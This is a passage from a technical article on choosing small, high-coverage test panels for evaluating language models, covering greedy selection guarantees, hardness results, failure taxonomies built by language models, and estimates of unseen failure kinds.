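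The opposite order is to pick greedily first and choose the remaining cases by exact search. Skowron and Faliszewski show that making the first X of the k picks greedily guarantees 1 − (X/k) × e^(−X/k) of the best panel's coverage. For a panel of ten, five greedy picks followed by an exact choice of the other five guarantee about 70%. Trying every opening set of five and finishing greedily guarantees about 84%, so exact search seems to help more at the start.

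Nemhauser and Wolsey also proved that no method using a comparable amount of computation can guarantee more for submodular scores in general. Coverage is a special case, so a method that uses the details of the approval table might still guarantee more.

Maximum coverage is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. An algorithm is fast in this sense if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm (P ≠ NP), so a fast method that always finds the best panel is unlikely to exist. But NP-hardness alone does not rule out a fast method that always finds a panel with at least 70% or 90% of the best possible coverage.

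Feige's 1998 paper *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for coverage can guarantee a share of the best score above 1 − 1/e by any fixed margin. Greedy selection therefore has the best guarantee of any fast method. This limit applies to methods that must work for every panel size k. If k is always three, for example, a computer can try all the panels in polynomial time. Feige also showed that the logarithm in set cover is essentially unavoidable, under the slightly stronger assumption that not every problem in NP can be solved in slightly more than polynomial time.

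The difficulty remains even when a perfect panel exists. O'Donnell and Sinop (2008), in *LP Relaxations, Randomized Rounding*, state the result in terms of distinguishing two kinds of pool. In the first, some k cases cover everything, while in the second, no k cases cover more than a share of 1 − 1/e + ε, where ε is a small positive number. An algorithm with a better guarantee could distinguish them, since its panel would cover more than that share only in the first kind of pool. Munagala and colleagues point out that Feige's proof works even when every case has the same number of approvals, so individual totals don't help in choosing cases. The best cases in a real pool are unlikely to be this hard to identify.

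### What the 2026 refutation changed

Trying every panel takes about Nᵏ steps for an input of size N. Feige's theorem does not rule out a method that beats 63% and runs much faster than that, even if it is not polynomial for every k. Researchers had ruled out such a method too, but they relied on stronger assumptions about a logic problem called 3-SAT.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the n variables satisfies every clause. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than zero. Gap-ETH is the stronger conjecture that exponential time is needed even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least some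 fixed fraction of the clauses.

Assuming Gap-ETH, Manurangsi's *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage* (2019) proved that no algorithm can beat an approximation ratio of 1 − 1/e (about 63%) in time T(k) × N^o(k), for any function T, where o(k) is an exponent that grows more slowly than k. This holds even when some k sets are guaranteed to cover everything. Lindeboom and colleagues took the result to mean that an algorithm guaranteeing more than 63% can do essentially no better than exhaustive search.

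OpenAI refuted ETH on 26 October 2026 with a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, an exponent that grows more slowly than n. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it independently. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT also solves the easier problem in Gap-ETH, so Gap-ETH is false too, and the bound on maximum coverage is no longer supported. The same is true of a related bound for some constant ratio, which *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More* (2024) derived from ETH alone.

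Exhaustive search may still be nearly the only way to get past 63%, but this is now an open question. Lance Fortnow stresses in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a claim can lose its support without being false. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that many other questions about whether known algorithms are the best possible are now open too.

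Researchers are re-proving some of the lost results under other assumptions. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recover many lower bounds, with slightly smaller exponents, from a weaker 1990 hypothesis that the new algorithms do not contradict. Their approximation results include bounds for a version of 3-SAT and for finding dense parts of networks. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, instead assumes that no algorithm can find k points that are all linked to one another in a network of n points in F(k) × nᶜ steps, with c fixed.

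That assumption still rules out an exact algorithm of the same kind for maximum coverage, because Skowron and Faliszewski showed that the problem is at least as hard. But according to *On Equivalence of Parameterized Inapproximability of k-Median, k-Max-Coverage, and 2-CSP* (2024), researchers could rule out getting arbitrarily close to the best score in that time only by assuming a further conjecture, the parameterized inapproximability hypothesis.

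More is known about covering everything. *Almost Optimal FPT Inapproximability for k-SetCover* (Guruswami and Ren, 2026) proves that, if Molter's assumption holds, even algorithms of this more generous kind cannot approximate the number of sets needed to within a factor of log n / log log n. The AI model GPT-6 Astra discovered the proof. *Near-Logarithmic Inapproximability of Parameterized Set Cover* (Lin and Zheng, 2026) reaches a similar limit. Greedy selection's logarithmic factor is therefore still close to the best possible.

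The refutation changes very little for a team choosing tests. Feige's theorem needs only P ≠ NP (or, for set cover, the slightly stronger assumption), and the refutation affects neither assumption. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't automatically speed up other problems. Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, where translation into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm doesn't help.

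### When few or many cases can reveal each failure

Feige's limit applies to approval tables in general, but some kinds are easier. Skowron and Faliszewski show that if at most p cases in the pool can reveal any one failure category, a team can discard most of a large pool. Keeping the 2pk/(1 − β) + k cases with the highest individual totals and trying every panel of k from this shortlist guarantees at least a share β of the best score.

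This works because cases with high totals cannot all overlap in the same few categories when each category has at most p approvals. If the best panel contains a case that is not on the shortlist, some shortlisted case can replace it with little loss of coverage. Skowron's later analysis shows that a shortlist of pk/(1 − β) + k cases is enough. With p = 3, k = 5 and a target of 90%, the shortlist has 155 cases, which gives about 700 million possible panels. A computer can check them all, and the number stays the same if the pool grows from a thousand cases to a million.

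Better guarantees are also possible when each category has many approvals, and ordinary greedy selection is enough to achieve them. Suppose that at least p of the m cases in the pool can reveal each category, and that x categories are still uncovered. Those categories have at least x × p approvals spread over at most m cases, so some case must cover at least x × p/m of them. Each round therefore covers at least a fraction p/m of the remaining categories, and after k rounds the panel covers at least 1 − e^(−pk/m) of all categories, not just those the best panel covers. Skowron and Faliszewski combine this with the ordinary guarantee to get 1 − e^(−max(pk/m, 1)).

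If a tenth of the test cases in the pool can reveal each category of failure, 20 greedy picks cover at least 86% of the categories and 30 cover at least 95%. Greedy selection covers all n categories once the number of picks k exceeds (m/p) × ln n, where m is the number of cases in the pool and p is the number that can reveal each category. With 100 categories and the same one-tenth share, 47 picks are enough.

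This result is less useful for testing than it looks, because p has to hold for every category and so depends on the rarest failure. Rare failures are also the ones a team is most likely to need help with. If only one of 1,000 cases can reveal a data leak, then p = 1, and the formula falls back to 63% for any panel of up to 1,000 cases, even if hundreds of cases can reveal each of the other failures.

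### Why the guarantee for rankings is better

Greedy selection has a better guarantee for committees of six or more under the original 1983 rule, which uses Borda points. Munagala and colleagues proved in 2021 that it reaches at least 1 − 2/(k + 1) of the best score for a committee of size k. For a committee of ten, that is 82%, compared with 65% under the ordinary guarantee.

A variant of greedy selection is called the Banzhaf algorithm. At each step it adds the candidate that would give the best average score if a random draw filled the remaining places. For a committee of size k, it guarantees at least 1 − 1/(k + 1) of the best possible score, or 91% for a committee of ten. No fast algorithm can have a better guarantee under a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP. Because the algorithm's choices depend on k, its smaller committees are not always part of its larger ones.

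Rankings are easier because even a random committee does well. With m candidates, a voter's favourite among k randomly drawn members has an average rank of (m + 1)/(k + 1). If ten members are drawn from 1,000 candidates, the average rank is 91st, which earns 910 of the 1,000 possible points. Under approval voting, a random panel of ten has a 1% chance of covering a failure that only one of the 1,000 cases can reveal.

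The better percentage is not a reason for a test team to switch to rankings, since it is higher partly because Borda scoring gives credit for cases that can't reveal the failure. If only five cases can reveal a failure, the case ranked 91st on that category's ballot can't, but the panel would still get 910 points for it.

### Finding the exact best panel

NP-hardness is a statement about how the work grows as problems get larger, and many test panels are small problems. To find the exact best panel, a team can write the selection as an integer program, a set of linear conditions on variables that must be whole numbers. Let x_c be 1 if case c is in the panel and 0 otherwise, let y_i be 1 if the panel covers category i and 0 otherwise, and let w_i be the category's weight. As before, A(i) is the set of cases that can reveal category i. The program is then:

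- Maximise the sum of w_i × y_i over all categories i.
- The sum of x_c over all cases c must equal k.
- For every category i, y_i must be no larger than the sum of x_c over the cases c in A(i).

The last condition ensures that the program counts a category only if the panel contains a case that can reveal it. In the example, the condition for category 5 is y_5 ≤ x_A + x_E, because only A and E can reveal it, and the condition for category 12 is y_12 ≤ x_B. With all weights equal to 1 and k = 2, the solution sets x_A and x_B to 1 and scores 12.

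Nemhauser and Wolsey (1981), in *Maximizing Submodular Set Functions*, developed integer programs for submodular scores in general and a branch-and-bound method for solving them. The solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the best possible score. It then splits the problem, for instance into panels with case A and panels without it, and computes a limit for each part. If a part's limit is no higher than the score of a panel already found, the solver can discard that part without searching it. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns the best panel it has found and an upper limit, so the team knows how far that panel's score could be below the best possible one.

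If failure categories are the voters, there may be only a dozen or a few dozen. Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018), in *Multiwinner Analogues of Plurality Rule*, studied a family of rules that includes one approval form of Chamberlin–Courant. They showed that the exact winner is manageable to compute when voters are few, even with many candidates. For coverage, the team can list every set of categories that a single case covers, then every set that two cases cover together, and so on up to k cases. Twelve categories have only 4,096 subsets, so choosing a panel of ten from 1,000 cases takes at most about 41 million simple steps. Each further category doubles the work, so an integer program is the better tool for a few dozen categories.

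If the panel has as many places as there are categories, the team can take one case for each category without computing anything. So in the basic set-up, a team will seldom have to accept 63% or even 83% of the best score. It can run greedy selection first, because that is fast, and then use a solver to check whether a better panel exists.

Greedy selection is more valuable when the electorate is large, such as a log of several hundred thousand recorded failures, or when scores are graded. An integer program for facility location needs a variable for every pair of a voter and a case that might represent it. Yao and colleagues used 61,498 prompts as both voters and candidates, which could require about 3.8 billion variables. Keeping only 308 matches per prompt, as they did, would still leave almost 19 million pairs. Greedy selection is also easier to adapt when the approval table is incomplete,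 because it only needs estimates of the marginal gains.

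## Where do the failure categories come from, and what do they miss?

The guarantees for greedy selection take the list of failure categories as given, so they don't help if the list is bad. A team can write its categories by hand, but language models now do much of this work. The models can sort failures the team already has or search for new ones.

### Sorting wrong answers into categories

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) start from wrong answers to existing benchmarks. Their method, ErrorMap, turns a collection of wrong answers into a list of categories. They used it to make ErrorAtlas, a general-purpose list.

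ErrorMap first analyzes wrong answers one at a time. A language model receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs and checks the wrong answer against each requirement. It then gives the first major error a short label, such as "causal misinterpretation". Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use the first error because it often causes later ones.

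To group the labels, the model then reads a batch of them with their frequencies and proposes categories with names and descriptions. It revises these as it reads more batches, then reviews the list for overlaps. Finally, it assigns every error to the single category that fits best. Repeating the procedure inside a category produces subcategories.

For ErrorAtlas, the team applied this to answers from 83 models on 35 datasets. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 wrong answers in total, and derived 17 top-level categories from them. The largest is "missing required element" with 15.6% of the errors, followed by "specification misinterpretation" with 11.5% and "logical reasoning error" with 9.1%. The smallest, with 0.7%, is "error detection failure", in which a model overlooks a mistake it should have found.

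One of their examples shows what a single label can leave out. The question asked for all positive whole numbers a, b and c that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1, but gave only one of them as its final answer. It also stopped before checking whether smaller values of a gave other solutions. The analysis recorded both faults, but the label was "incomplete solution set". A person filling in an approval table could reasonably have ticked both "missing required element" and "incomplete reasoning".

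### Accuracy and stability

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the results with another language model, Qwen2.5-72B. It accepted 91% of the analyses of individual errors. To test the categories, they showed it an error with two categories, the assigned one and a random one, and asked which fitted better. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. "Incomplete reasoning" is harder to distinguish from "missing required element" than from "unit conversion error", and an approval table depends on the hard distinctions too.

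They also report that the categories fit 95.2% of 7,049 wrong answers. However, they appear to have built the categories from these same answers, so the figure is only weak evidence that the categories would fit new failures.

The labels were less stable. The team reworded the prompt for the first stage and compared 100 of the resulting labels with the originals by hand. In 25% of the comparisons, the new label named a different error. In the rest, the two labels overlapped or differed only in how specific they were.

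They then built the whole list again in two other ways.

| | Original list | Larger rerun | Smaller rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b, reworded prompt | qwen-30b-thinking |
| Share of failures sampled | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Original categories that reappeared | – | 15 of 17 | 9 of 17 |

The larger rerun lost only the rare categories "false positive detection" and "error detection failure". The smaller one had no equivalent of "factual error", "inappropriate refusal" or "tool/API usage error". Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider the process robust because the larger rerun differed mainly in uncommon categories. That is reasonable for describing common errors, but a panel meant to catch uncommon failures needs those categories as voters.

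The reruns also changed how many votes a kind of failure would have. "Missing required element" was one category in the original list but matched three in each rerun. In the larger rerun, the three were missing content, policy violations, and mismatches of tone or style.

*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compared repeated runs of two methods on software engineering texts. TnT-LLM, the procedure that ErrorMap follows when it groups labels, was less stable than a method that clusters the texts by their embeddings and calls the language model less often.

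People also disagree about categories. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports initial agreement of only about 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main reasons were ambiguous boundary cases and different readings of the detailed failure types. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), language models that labelled whole debates could sometimes recover broad categories but did especially badly on fine ones. A more detailed list can separate more kinds of failure, but its ticks are less reliable.

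### Searching for failures and clustering them

*ProbeLLM* starts with some questions from a benchmark, then uses a language model to write new questions for the model under test, the target. It doesn't need an existing log of failures.

The questions form a tree in which each node is a question the target has already answered, and its branches are new questions based on it. The program can extend the tree in two ways. In macro mode, it groups the questions tried so far by topic, gives the question writer a typical one from each group, and requests a question on a different topic. In micro mode, the writer changes details of an existing question, such as a name or an attribute, to find out whether similar questions also cause failures.

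To decide which branch v of a node u to extend, the program calculates

score(v) = p(v) + β × √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here p(v) is the share of new questions from that branch that the target got wrong, N is the number of times the program has visited a node, and β sets how strongly the program favours unexplored branches. Suppose β is 1 and the program has visited u 12 times. A branch with six failures in ten visits scores 1.10, while a branch with one failure in two visits scores 1.61. So the program extends the less explored branch, although its failure rate so far is lower.

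The method uses only questions whose answers can be checked. The question writer can run Python code or search the web to work out the answers. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the reference answers correct.

After the search, a language model describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one. Another model converts the question and this description into an embedding, because with the question alone, failures would mostly cluster by topic rather than by type of mistake. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense groups of failures and marks isolated ones as noise. Finally, a language model writes a description of each group. It receives typical failures and some at the edge of the group, each paired with a similar question that the target answered correctly, so it can describe where the weakness ends.

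With 500 new questions per target, *ProbeLLM* found 11 clusters of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 for Llama 3.1 8B. Clustering their failures on existing benchmarks gave two and four, respectively. But 51% of the failures *ProbeLLM* found for Claude and 37% of those for Llama belonged to no cluster. If the clusters become the voters, these failures are not represented among them. Some may be isolated slips, but others may be the first examples of a real but uncommon weakness. Even the smallest minimum cluster size tested for HDBSCAN was three, so a kind of failure that appeared only twice could not become a category.

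The settings also affect which failures are clustered together. Across 25 combinations of settings, pairs of failures that shared a cluster at least once did so in 55% to 82% of the combinations on average, depending on the target. *ProbeLLM* presents this as high stability. It may be enough to identify a model's main weaknesses, but it leaves considerable doubt about which failures belong to the same voter.

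### From labels to an approval table

A team can turn ErrorMap's output into an approval table by ticking a category for a case whenever a model's wrong answer to that case received that label. With only one model, each case has at most one tick, so the team doesn't need a voting rule. With several models, a case can get more than one tick, for example if one model miscalculates and another uses the wrong output format. ErrorAtlas analysed only a tenth of the failures, so a team would have to run the analysis on all the failures in its own pool, but it could keep the 17 categories and skip the grouping stage.

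*ProbeLLM* has the same limitation, since it assigns each failure to at most one cluster. A team can use each cluster's written description to check whether other cases in the pool reveal the same weakness.

Allowing only one label per failure loses much of the overlap between categories. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of how models fail at reasoning, reports that categories occurred together in 50.1% of failures. In those cases, which category is recorded depends on the rule for choosing between them.

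It is better to ask a separate yes-or-no question for each category. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) does this for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It defines 18 failure types with short descriptions and examples, and annotators mark every failed run as a match or no match for each type. Two panels of three people marked 182 failed runs, and a failure type was included in the final label if even one annotator marked a match. Grouping these labels by task would give an approval table almost directly, though accepting a single annotator's match probably lets in some false matches.

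Some apparent failures come from errors in the test. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* traced one puzzling result to two translated problems that had lost an essential clause. The models had solved different problems from the ones in the answer key, but the grading system recorded reasoning failures. A team should read some examples from each category before giving it a vote.

### How splitting categories changes the panel

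In the earlier pool of five cases and twelve categories, greedy selection chose C and then B for a panel of two. These cover ten categories and miss categories 5 and 6. Now suppose that the team splits each of those two categories in two, and that any case that revealed the old category reveals both of its parts.

| Case | Categories revealed before the split | Categories revealed after the split |
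|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 7 |
| E | 2 | 3 |

Case A now reveals 8 of the 14 categories, so greedy selection picks it first. Case B adds the other 6, which completes the coverage. The panel has improved even though the cases and the model have not changed.

An exact search would have found A and B even before the split. But splitting can also change the result of an exact search, as it did in the earlier pool of P, Q and R.

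Splitting a category into m parts has the same effect as multiplying its weight by m if the same cases reveal every part. A team that lists nine kinds of reasoning error and one kind of privacy leak gives reasoning nine times the weight of privacy, perhaps without meaning to.

A finer list can also expose a gap. Suppose the team splits category 5, "invented source", into invented papers and invented quotations from real papers. If A reveals only the invented papers and E only the invented quotations, then A and B together cover only 12 of the 13 categories. Their coverage seemed complete under the old list because a single tick for category 5 stood for both failures.

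There may be no correct number of failure categories. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes recorded failures, the categories people sort them into, and the underlying failure modes that the categories approximate. It cites ErrorAtlas's 17 categories as a list that depends on how finely its makers chose to divide errors. Nobody can observe the underlying modes directly, and the paper notes that no independent study has measured how well the categories match them.

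### Merging, weighting and using several lists

One way to limit the effect of splitting is to merge categories that the same repair would fix. *The Architecture of Errors* observes that one intervention usually addresses several categories. If better access to a calculator would prevent both computation errors and unit conversion errors, a developer may not need separate tests for them. But merging can also hide gaps, because it reduces the number of missed categories whenever the panel misses at least one of the merged ones, and it never increases that number.

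Another way is to fix the weight of each broad category and divide it equally among its parts, so that if a category with a weight of 1 has m parts, each gets 1/m. Splitting a category then leaves every panel's score unchanged, provided that the same cases reveal all the parts. In the example, A's score goes back from eight to six. This removes the distortion, but it also removes the accidental benefit of the split. Greedy selection chooses C and B again, so the team needs an exact search to find A and B.

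The team still has to choose weights for the broad categories. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) describes a way to measure how much each failure mode contributes to wrong answers. A program adds the conditions for a failure to problems that the model solved and removes them from problems that it got wrong. The program then calculates each mode's Shapley value, which is its average effect on correctness when the modes are added in every possible order. These values could help a team improve accuracy, but they don't measure harm. A weakness that causes many trivial errors could get more weight than one that causes rare but serious errors.

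A team can also check its panel against more than one list of failure categories. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of 705 problems that users reported with open-source language models, lists 33 detailed symptoms and 27 root causes. The team can fill in an approval table for each list, choose a panel using one table and score it on the other. If a panel covers 30 of the 33 symptoms but only 12 of the 27 causes, how complete it looks depends heavily on which list the team uses.

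The team can choose one panel for both lists by maximising the average of the two coverage shares. This average is still a weighted coverage score, with a weight of 1/66 for each symptom and 1/54 for each cause, so the guarantee for greedy selection applies.

A more cautious team might want to maximise the lower of the two shares, but then the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose case X covers one symptom and no causes, while case Y covers one cause and no symptoms. Either case alone leaves the lower share at zero, but together they raise it. Y therefore adds more to a panel that contains X than to an empty panel, so the score isn't submodular. When greedy selection starts from an empty panel, neither case improves the score. An integer program can still find the best panel by maximising a number that must be no larger than either share.

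### Failures that are on no list

Covering every category on a list guarantees nothing about failures that nobody has recorded. A log of past failures can, however, give an estimate of how common they are. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a log has n failures, and s of them are the only ones of their kind, then

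estimated share of future failures that are of unseen kinds = s/n

If 8 of 200 logged failures are each the only one of their kind, an estimated 8/200, or 4%, of future failures will be of kinds not in the log. Even a panel that covers every kind in the log was not chosen to reveal these.

Suppose one of the 200 records is removed at random. Its kind is missing from the other 199 only if it was the sole example, which is true of 8 of the 200 records. If the order of the records doesn't matter, the removed record could just as well have been the latest to arrive, so s/n estimates the chance that a failure is of a new kind after 199 others. After 200, that chance is the same or slightly lower, so the estimate is a little too high on average, by at most 1/n, or half a percentage point here.

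Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose using the estimate to decide whether software is ready for release. The estimate is an upper bound only on average, though they call it a conservative one. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of the simulations. With 100 reports, that share rose to 89%.

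A log of 200 failures is also small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a known guarantee that, with a probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true share by no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

With 200 records and 95% confidence, this margin is about 36 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a true share of up to 40%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 10,300 records. The actual error will usually be much smaller, because the formula has to hold for every possible mix of failures, but 4% is still a rough figure.

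The 4% is also a share of failures, not of all uses of the model. If the model fails in 5% of conversations, a failure of an unseen kind should occur in about 0.2% of them, or one in 500. These failures could be of one kind or a hundred, and the estimate doesn't measure how serious they are.

The estimate mainly assumes that the logged failures and future ones are random draws from the same source. A log produced by searching for failures doesn't meet this assumption, because the search concentrates on weak points. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a similar use of the estimate in automated testing, with bugs in place of ecology's species, to find the chance that the next generated test input will expose something new. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, this chance depends on how the testing tool generates inputs, so it is not the chance that a user will meet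 a new bug. Removing duplicate reports also ruins the estimate. If the log keeps one record of each kind of failure, every record is the only one of its kind and the estimate is 100%.

A new version of the model can also break the assumption. *ProbeLLM* used the same method on two OpenAI models and found 16 clusters of failures for GPT-3.5 Turbo and five for GPT-5.2. Some of the newer model's failures were in very specialised areas of science. Failures that users don't notice may never enter the log.

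The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides the categories. Suppose ten categories in the log have exactly two records each, and the team splits each of them into two categories with one record each. The number of records that are alone in their category rises from 8 to 28, and the estimate rises from 4% to 14%. If every record had its own category, the estimate would be 100%, and if all 200 shared one category, it would be zero.

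In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) saw a similar effect in data from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. They started with 14 activities, then used the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to divide these into 44 and finally 78 states. Each division increased the estimated share of situations with too little data.

In ErrorAtlas, even the rarest of the 17 categories has about 50 wrong answers, so the Good–Turing estimate for the top-level list is zero. This does not rule out unknown failures, because almost any failure can fit into categories this broad. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* warns that automatic labelling may put new kinds of failure into generic categories. A team should therefore calculate the estimate with the most detailed categories that its annotators can apply consistently.

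### Writing a new case when the pool has none

Sometimes a known category has no ticks in the approval table, which means no case in the pool can reveal it. A larger panel or a better selection method won't help, so somebody has to write a new case.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar problem with human voters, which is how to find a few statements that represent the opinions of many people. The statements don't have to be ones that participants have already written. For n people and k statements, the process works as follows.

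1. Ask a language model for a statement that suits about n/k of the people who are not yet represented, making the least satisfied person in that group as satisfied as possible.
2. Add the statement to the list.
3. Remove the n/k people whom it suits best, and repeat the process with the others.

Fish and colleagues tried this with a survey of 100 US residents about abortion policy, using GPT-4o to write statements and predict how people would rate them. They then assigned the five resulting statements to a new sample of 100 people, 84 of whom said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

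To adapt this process, a test team would replace the unrepresented people with uncovered failure categories. It would ask a language model for a case that reveals as many of these as possible, check the result, and remove the categories the new case covers. Each case can cover more than n/k categories, since the Chamberlin–Courant rule doesn't require cases to represent equal numbers of voters.

It may be better for the team to decide which categories to combine. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o struggled to identify people who could agree on a statement but wrote good statements once it had a suitable group, so they used clustering to form the groups. Some failures, such as a wrong unit conversion and a refusal to answer, would be hard to test together in a single case.

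The proof for greedy selection also covers this process. Suppose each new case adds at least a share γ of what the best possible new case would add. Each round then closes at least γ/k of the gap to the best panel, so after k rounds

score ≥ [1 − (1 − γ/k)ᵏ] × OPT ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) × OPT

This is the usual 63% if γ is 1, 55% if γ is 0.8 and 39% if γ is 0.5. OPT is the score of the best panel anyone could write, which may be much higher than that of the best panel in the pool. A follow-up study, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves that the fairness guarantee for statements also weakens gradually as the language model's answers become less accurate.

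Unlike people who summarise opinions, a test team can run a new case and see what happens. If a model fails in the expected way, the team gives the case its tick. If the current model passes, the team could try the case on an older model known to have the weakness, since it might still reveal the failure there. The search in *ProbeLLM* wrote and checked questions for an average of less than $0.10 each. Its micro mode could produce variations on a rare failure, and its macro mode could look for failures not yet on the list.

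### A fixed panel can wear out

If a team publishes its panel, developers can train models on it. A model may then learn to handle those cases while keeping the underlying weakness. The coverage score would not reveal this, because it is calculated from the approval table rather than the model's latest answers. A and B would still cover all 14 categories even if a model had memorised the right answers to both.

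There seems to be no published experiment on how quickly a panel chosen for coverage stops being useful, but *ProbeLLM* includes a related one. It trained two models on mixtures of questions they had got wrong and questions they had answered correctly. As the training set grew to 150–200 examples, the models improved on error-prone questions, while their results on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same. The training was meant to repair the models, and the improvement may well have been real. Still, it shows that a small amount of training can raise scores on the kind of question a panel contains, and most panels would have far fewer than 150 cases.

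The team can keep its panel private and periodically replace the cases with new ones that reveal the same categories of failure. Running old and new cases together would also show whether the old ones still detect these failures. If a model passes the old case for invented sources but fails several new ones, the old case no longer reveals that weakness in that model, and the team should remove its tick for that category.

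## What if the approval table is incomplete or wrong?

The previous sections assume a complete and correct approval table. To build one, a team must run at least one model on every case in the pool and judge which failures each answer shows. With 1,000 cases and 12 failure categories, the team needs at least 1,000 runs and 12,000 judgements before choosing any test cases.

For AI agents, the runs alone can be expensive. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass through SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, costs several hundred dollars. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) puts the cost of OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, at up to thousands of dollars per model. But published costs are unreliable. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that agents' reported costs differed by a factor of up to 11.7 from estimates based on the amount of text processed, so a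 team should measure its own costs on a small trial first.

### When the table pays for itself

Suppose that a run costs $0.50 and a judgement costs $0.01. Running one model on all 1,000 cases and judging every answer for 12 categories then costs $620. One model may avoid a failure that another shows, so the team might build the table from three models, for $1,860. After that, testing each new model on a panel of 20 cases costs $12.40, which is $607.60 less than testing it on the whole pool, so the total savings exceed the cost of the table by the fourth new model.

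*EarlyEval* mentions development cycles with dozens of runs, which would repay the cost several times over. A team testing only two or three models would do better to run the whole pool on them. If the team already has the three models' answers from earlier tests, it pays only for the judgements, which cost $360 in this example.

But a random panel of 20 also costs $12.40 per model and needs no table, so the table saves no money compared with random selection. It is worth building only if the chosen panel reveals failures that a random one would miss.

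### Missing entries

A team that can't fill in every entry can start by counting the unknown ones as unticked and choosing a panel from that table. The panel's real coverage is at least as high as its score if the known ticks are right. If the team instead counts the unknown entries as ticked and finds the best panel with a solver, that panel's score is an upper limit on what any panel of the same size could cover. When the two scores are close, the missing entries aren't worth filling in.

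If the team doesn't fill the whole table, it has to decide which entries to fill. Lindeboom and colleagues count the queries this takes, where each query asks one voter about one candidate. With n voters and m candidates, a full table takes nm queries. They prove that a team that fixes all its questions in advance may need about m² queries to get close to the 63% guarantee of greedy selection.

The difficulty is telling which cases reveal the same failures. Suppose 50 cases each reveal half of a certain group of failures, but 49 reveal the same half and one reveals the other half. Judged individually, all 50 look equally good. To find the odd one out, the team has to check it and one of the others against the same failures. If the team doesn't know in advance which cases belong to the 50, its list of questions has to cover a large share of the roughly m²/2 possible pairs of cases.

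A team that can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers has a much easier job. It can put any of the 50 on the panel and then ask only about the failures that case doesn't reveal. If it started with one of the 49, the odd one out is the only case in the group that reveals those remaining failures. Lindeboom and colleagues show that such a team needs about m queries, up to logarithmic factors. It can't manage with many fewer, because if only one case reveals any failures, the team may have to check nearly every case to find it.

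Their sampling version of greedy selection estimates the marginal gains instead of counting them. Each round has three steps.

1. Divide the remaining cases into small groups, and add the current panel to each group.
2. For each group, draw ℓ voters at random and ask them about every case in the group.
3. Estimate each case's marginal gain as the share of sampled voters who approve it but approve nothing in the panel, and add the case with the largest estimate to the panel.

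The number of queries does not depend on the number of voters, so the method saves work only when there are many voters. Lindeboom and colleagues give an example with 1,000 candidates, eight places and groups of 20 that aims to reach 85% of the greedy guarantee with 95% confidence. Their formula gives ℓ = 326 and 4,329,280 queries in total. (They print 432,920, which seems to be missing a digit.) A full table has fewer entries than that unless there are more than 4,329 voters. With 12 failure categories, it has 12,000 entries, so sampling would take about 360 times as many queries. Filling in the table is therefore the better choice for a team whose voters are failure categories, while sampling makes sense for a log of many thousands of recorded failures.

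The guarantee is weaker than it looks, even for a large log. If only eight of a million voters approve any case, a sample of 326 voters will almost certainly include none of them, and the method will have no approvals to guide its choice. Lindeboom and colleagues' proof appears to mix numbers of voters with shares of voters. It does support a limit on the share of all voters that the panel loses through sampling errors, but that limit is above 100% with the settings in the example, so it guarantees nothing.

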